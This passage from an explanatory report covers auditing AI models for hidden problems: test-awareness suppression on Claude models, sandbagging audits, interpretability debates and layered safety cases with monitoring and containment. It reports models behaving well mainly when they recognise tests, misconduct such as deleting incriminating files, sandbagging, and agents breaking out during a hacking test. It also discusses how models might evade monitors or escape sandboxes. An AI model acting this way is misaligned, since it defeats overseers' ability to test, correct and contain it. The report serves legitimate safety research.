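Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the first set of scenarios, but only some of these suppressions led to misconduct. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without intervention. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were about 11% in the first set and over 40% in the second.

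The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from before the end of training. Suppression had a larger effect on this version, in some cases raising misconduct above the level of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers infer that the later training also improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

### Whether the suppression did what it was meant to

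Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the effect was specific to the chosen features. It is weaker evidence for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not set those to the same strength. With 100 prompts per direction, a true failure rate of up to about 3% is also plausible even after no failures (by the rule of three), so the increases of one or two percentage points could be chance.

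Suppression may also have damaged the model's competence. The researchers used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. When the suppressed model deleted the incriminating files, it did not write out the reasoning that usually accompanied such misconduct. Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning. Testing the model on ordinary problems under the same suppression would help to distinguish these possibilities from an effect of test awareness.

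A direction could also combine recognition of a test with, for example, a tendency to behave ethically. Suppressing it would then cause misconduct even if recognising tests had no effect on behaviour. Anthropic cannot rule this out but considers it less likely, because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

Subtraction can also overshoot because it pushes the activations towards those for an ordinary conversation. This may add a signal that the situation is real, as well as remove the signal for a test. The experiment then shows how the model acts with the added signal, which may differ from how it acts with neither signal.

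To check whether the features matter without intervention, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore explain a small part of the normal variation in behaviour.

The researchers measured awareness mainly by what the model wrote, so successful suppression may have removed only the model's remarks about being tested and not its recognition of the test. The system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives some evidence of this. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that suppression made the model mention a test less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If the model still recognises the test after suppression, unchanged behaviour does not show that recognition is unimportant.

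Suppression made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may identify misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, even in real use. In the second case, suppression would have disabled a safeguard that normally works outside tests too.

Amplifying the differences between two models gives another sign of unspoken awareness. For each possible next token, Anthropic took the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from an older model, and calculated

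amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a token's score rose from 1.0 to 1.5 between the two models, α = 1 gives an amplified score of 2.0. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test, but the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This suggests that some information about the test was already present in the scores, too weakly to appear in the text.

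### Test awareness in newer models

By September 2026, Anthropic was looking in its routine audits for signs that a model was aware of being tested but did not say so. These audits place a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the internal results for several models. For each transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internal states, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that it is connected to a specific choice. The share of transcripts with at least 6 was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Claude Opus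 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

The 36% figure does not mean that the model would otherwise have misbehaved in 36% of the scenarios. It might have acted the same way in many of them for other reasons, and the score does not measure whether awareness improved the choice or made it worse. cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Suppression experiments like those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could provide one, if they used the same controls.

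An auditor could set aside the transcripts that show test awareness, but these may include the most important ones. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts with no misconduct, and 360 of them show test awareness. The other 640 would put the rate of misconduct below about 3/640, or 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the full set. This assumes that the 640 scenarios are as tempting as the rest, but the most tempting scenarios may also look the most contrived, and so be the ones set aside. The internal tools may also have missed awareness in some of the 640.

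Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The research organisation METR (2026) tested the model before release and examined how much it might accelerate AI research. METR states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, so the summary cannot serve as an independent check on Anthropic's rating.

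### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden problem. The audit detects the problem in 70% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the problem, and the audit misses 30 of them. The other 900 also get a clean result. The probability that a model with a clean result has the problem is therefore

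30 / (30 + 900) ≈ 3.2%

The audit has reduced the risk to about a third of what it was. How much a clean result reduces the risk depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% (average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*) | 8.0% |
| 58% (best tool in *AuditBench*) | 4.5% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The two rates from *AuditBench* are only illustrations here, because its agent could make ten guesses and knew that there was something to find.

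If there are no false alarms, a positive result proves that the problem exists. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, however, the audit would flag 70 of the 100 models with the problem and 270 of the 900 without it, so a flagged model would have only a 21% chance of having it. In the first phase of the UK exercise, the blue team flagged all three harmless models but only one of the two that were sandbagging, and at rates like those, a flag would slightly lower the probability that a model was sandbagging.

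An auditor can reduce false alarms by following up a suspicious readout. The auditor can either get the model to produce the behaviour, as the agent did when it questioned the model about AI policy, or show that changing the activations changes the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either result is much stronger evidence than a feature with a worrying label.

If two audits each caught 70% of problems independently, two clean results would reduce the risk of a problem from 10% to 1%. Repeating an audit with the same tools reduces the risk less, because the repeat tends to miss the same problems. Using only ordinary chat, the agent in *AuditBench* identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. If the tools cannot detect a problem at all, more runs will not reduce the risk that it is present.

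Detection rates also come from tests on models with planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to audit than models that acquired a problem in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, readable part of the activations, which could make them easier to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They used a gentler method to train new versions of 80 *Pando* models with the same hidden rules. The original models had lost some general ability, and their written reasoning no longer resembled that of their base model. The new versions were closer to the base model. Where general ability improved most, the logit lens, a tool that reads intermediate activations as if they were the network's final ones, also tended to improve most at revealing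 the rule. Some internal tools may therefore have done badly in earlier comparisons partly because the training that planted the rules had damaged the models.

An auditor who is unsure whether a measured detection rate applies to a new model can average over the possibilities. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 70%, as measured on models with a planted problem, or zero, because the new model recognises the audit and hides the problem. The average detection rate is then 35%. If 100 out of 1,000 models have the problem, the audit would miss 65 of them, and a model that passes would still have a 6.7% chance (65/965) of having the problem.

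## Whether inspection can support a reliability claim

The audits caught some hidden problems and missed others. Researchers disagree about whether better tools could make a clean result dependable and whether anyone needs an explanation of a network to trust it.

### Partial understanding and the whole network

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects inspection to become like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

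Amodei argues that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceitful, because a deceitful model would answer questions about itself deceitfully. Training may also teach a model to look well behaved without being so. If developers don't train on what inspection finds, this training pressure doesn't distort the findings, so they provide a separate check on the model.

He does not claim that anyone understands a whole model. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so researchers may have found only about 3% of them. Even a small share could be useful. If a harmful tendency involved 50 features, and researchers had an independent 3% chance of having found each one, they would have a 78% chance of having found at least one (1 − 0.97^50). Somebody would still have to recognise it as a warning.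 The chances also may not be independent, because the tools learn features from ordinary text and could miss every feature of a tendency that ordinary text never activates.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe that inspection was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) and argues that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than inspection. Inspection tools also miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and many messy special-case rules. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, an inspector would have to rule one out among those rules as well.

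Nanda guesses that deception would lie in the clean part, but he is not sure. The value of finding no problems depends heavily on whether he is right. Suppose that 10% of models have a problem and that the tools find every problem in the clean part and none in the tail. If 90% of problems lie in the clean part, finding none lowers the risk that a model has a problem from 10% to 1.1%. If only half do, the risk falls to 5.3%.

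One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and would not have to prove the rest harmless. Nanda replied that a reconstruction of the understood part can carry over more than its makers understand, for example in the exact values of its activations. He mainly doubted whether anyone could reach that level of understanding. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations cover only 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model that they address.

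Another comment argued that inspectors need only find out whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, because a capable and nearly aligned model will either conceal its aims or help people correct them. This trend is easier to measure than the absence of deception, but a detector that gradually stopped working would also show deception falling.

Nanda has said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models. If probes did so in blind audits, without flagging harmless decoys, that should move him towards Amodei's view. If inspection still missed many planted problems at the end of 2027, Anthropic would have missed its goal, though Amodei's longer-term forecast could still come true.

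### The cost of an explanation

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team turned away from seeking complete explanations of models. The team now chooses measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal and tests its methods on current models. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on test awareness, where simple changes to activations proved more effective than complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises his view as "probably dead" for the field's most ambitious vision. A pragmatic method can find real problems without a full explanation of the model, but its successes do not show how many problems it misses.

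Christiano is making the opposite bet. Paul Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), explains why he has gone back to lead ARC, the non-profit that wants to estimate failure rates from weights. He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants a replacement ready. An algorithm would find the explanations, and no human would need to understand them. The plan depends on two claims:

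- **Explanations exist.** Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually made sense of nearly every surprising result of this kind.
- **They are affordable.** Explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He gives this less than even odds.

For the second claim, he argues that mathematicians can reliably explain by hand the phenomena they find by hand. Training finds much more complex behaviours by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, so perhaps gradient descent can find the explanations too.

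The dispute is mainly about how the computation needed to explain a model grows with the computation needed to train it. If explaining a model always took ten times as much computation as training it, a developer could plan for that. If the computation for explanation grew with the square of the computation for training, a model that took 1,000 times as much to train would take a million times as much to explain.

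The evidence so far is discouraging. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights but not one with 432. Language models can easily do the tasks these small networks perform, so ARC considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for understanding language models. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work might cut the overall risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and considers this a good use of the resources.

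Christiano also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. A method that matched sampling on the 432-weight network would support his view, but it would not show how the compute required grows with network size. If the method also worked on networks ten and a hundred times larger, and its compute grew no faster than training compute, Nanda's team would have a reason to reconsider. If its compute grew much faster than training compute, that would count against Christiano's second claim.

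If the bet succeeds, the explanations could help predict failures that ordinary tests miss. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An explanation of why it is accurate in training could show that it would be less accurate elsewhere.

### When accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether trust needs an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. He argues that when causal knowledge is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

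The argument for relying on testing alone is strong when errors are visible and tolerable and new cases resemble the tested ones. If a hospital can accept one error in 1,000 scans, about 3,000 error-free cases are enough by the rule of three, and an explanation of the model's reasoning would add little. But keeping the chance of any catastrophe over a billion uses below 0.1% requires a failure rate below one in a trillion per use, which would take about 3 trillion error-free tests to show. The comparison with medicine also fails for a model that recognises tests because, unlike a drug, it may act differently when it is being tested.

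Another reason Amodei and Nanda disagree is that they have different error rates in mind. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, while Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to catch "most" problems. A tool that caught 90% of problems would meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard.

Some decisions require explanations for reasons unrelated to reliability. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, which the law requires lenders to explain. A lender could meet this requirement even if its system makes many mistakes.

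A recent case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The original tests were not enough, but it was supervised use that exposed the failures.

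London's position would be harder to defend if explanations repeatedly predicted failures that careful trials had missed. It would gain support if the accuracy measured in trials held up in new settings while explanations that experts had accepted turned out to be wrong.

### Proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets a more demanding standard than either testing or inspection. It calls for three components:

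- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to outside checking, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model would add the movement of the aircraft, which Reluplex's proofs about the collision avoidance networks left out. The assumptions would also be written down, so other people could challenge them.

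The world model then becomes the weak point. Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a billion, but there is a 2% chance that the world model leaves out something that could cause a failure. The proof alone then cannot justify an overall limit below about 2%. The safety specification is also hard to write, since nobody has a formula for harm caused by a general-purpose assistant.

Sceptics should take the approach more seriously if a guarantee for a complicated system, such as one that controls a power grid, held through years of unusual conditions. Supporters should lose confidence if verified systems kept causing harm that their specifications allowed.

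### Building a safety case

Developers have to make decisions before anyone settles these disputes. They can combine imperfect evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the idea to training. It argues that developers of the most capable models should need structured safety documentation before they continue any run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because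 each new level of capability brings new complexity.

A simple example shows how such a case could combine tests, internal evidence and containment. Its main claim is that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Suppose such harm requires all three of the following events, with invented probabilities:

| Event | Evidence about it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts something harmful | behavioural tests and inspection of activations | 5% |
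| Monitoring does not stop the attempt in time | trials with planted misbehaviour | 20% |
| The attempt gets past containment | deliberate attacks on the sandbox | 2% |

If each probability already assumes the events above it, the risk is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The layout also shows how much the estimate depends on each kind of evidence. If critics rejected the tests and the inspection entirely, the developer would have to assume that the model will attempt harm, and the risk would be 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%, or 20 times higher.

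Internal evidence can also support the claim about monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models.

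OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Containment may therefore have to hold for an hour after the monitoring system detects a possible breach.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its models in sandboxes and virtual machines with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It no longer relies on sandboxing alone, because its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains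 wider access. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review.

### Checks with the same blind spot

The figure of one in 5,000 would be far too low if the developer had measured each safeguard separately. A model that attempts harm after passing every test may be able to recognise tests, and it may recognise monitoring too. A model that can evade monitoring may also be unusually good at escaping containment. If monitoring fails against such a model 60% of the time, and containment then fails 30% of the time, the risk is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.9%, which is 45 times the original figure with the same safeguards.

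The general rule for two checks is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying the two overall miss rates is correct only if a miss by the first check makes a miss by the second no more likely. Suppose each check misses 30% of problems, but 20% of all problems lie in a blind spot that the checks share. Each check then misses one in eight of the remaining problems, at random. Adding more checks of this kind soon stops helping:

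| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

The same thing happens, less severely, whenever some problems are harder to detect than others. Let m be the probability that a check misses a particular problem, and suppose that a second check finds the same problems equally hard. On average, the probability that both miss is

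E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m)

Here E is the average over all problems and Var is the variance. In the example, (E[m])² is 0.09 and the variance is 0.1225, which add up to 21.3%. The variance is zero only if every problem is equally hard to detect.

A less accurate check can therefore add more than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of those of the existing check. If a developer already has one check from the example, adding a second with the same blind spot leaves 21.3% of problems undetected. Adding a check that misses 60% of problems, but does so independently of the first, leaves 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Nanda similarly argues that inspection is useful as one layer among several, even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as its errors are not strongly correlated with theirs.

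Christiano worries that existing methods share weaknesses. Monitoring and control methods may all fail once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Methods that try to shape what a model learns may all fail if very capable models learn to do whatever earns reward, however developers set up the training.

A developer can partly measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same planted problems and counting how many both miss. If each check misses 30 out of 100 and both miss the same 21, multiplying their miss rates would wrongly predict only 9 shared misses. But the count applies only to the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.

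Independent checks can also lose their independence through use. Amodei compares inspection to a hidden test set and warns developers to be very hesitant about training on its results. He adds that even consulting it too often during one production run gradually leaks information into training. Suppose a scan detects 70% of models with a certain problem, and a developer retrains after each detection without fixing the problem. If the scans' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.7^5 = 83%.
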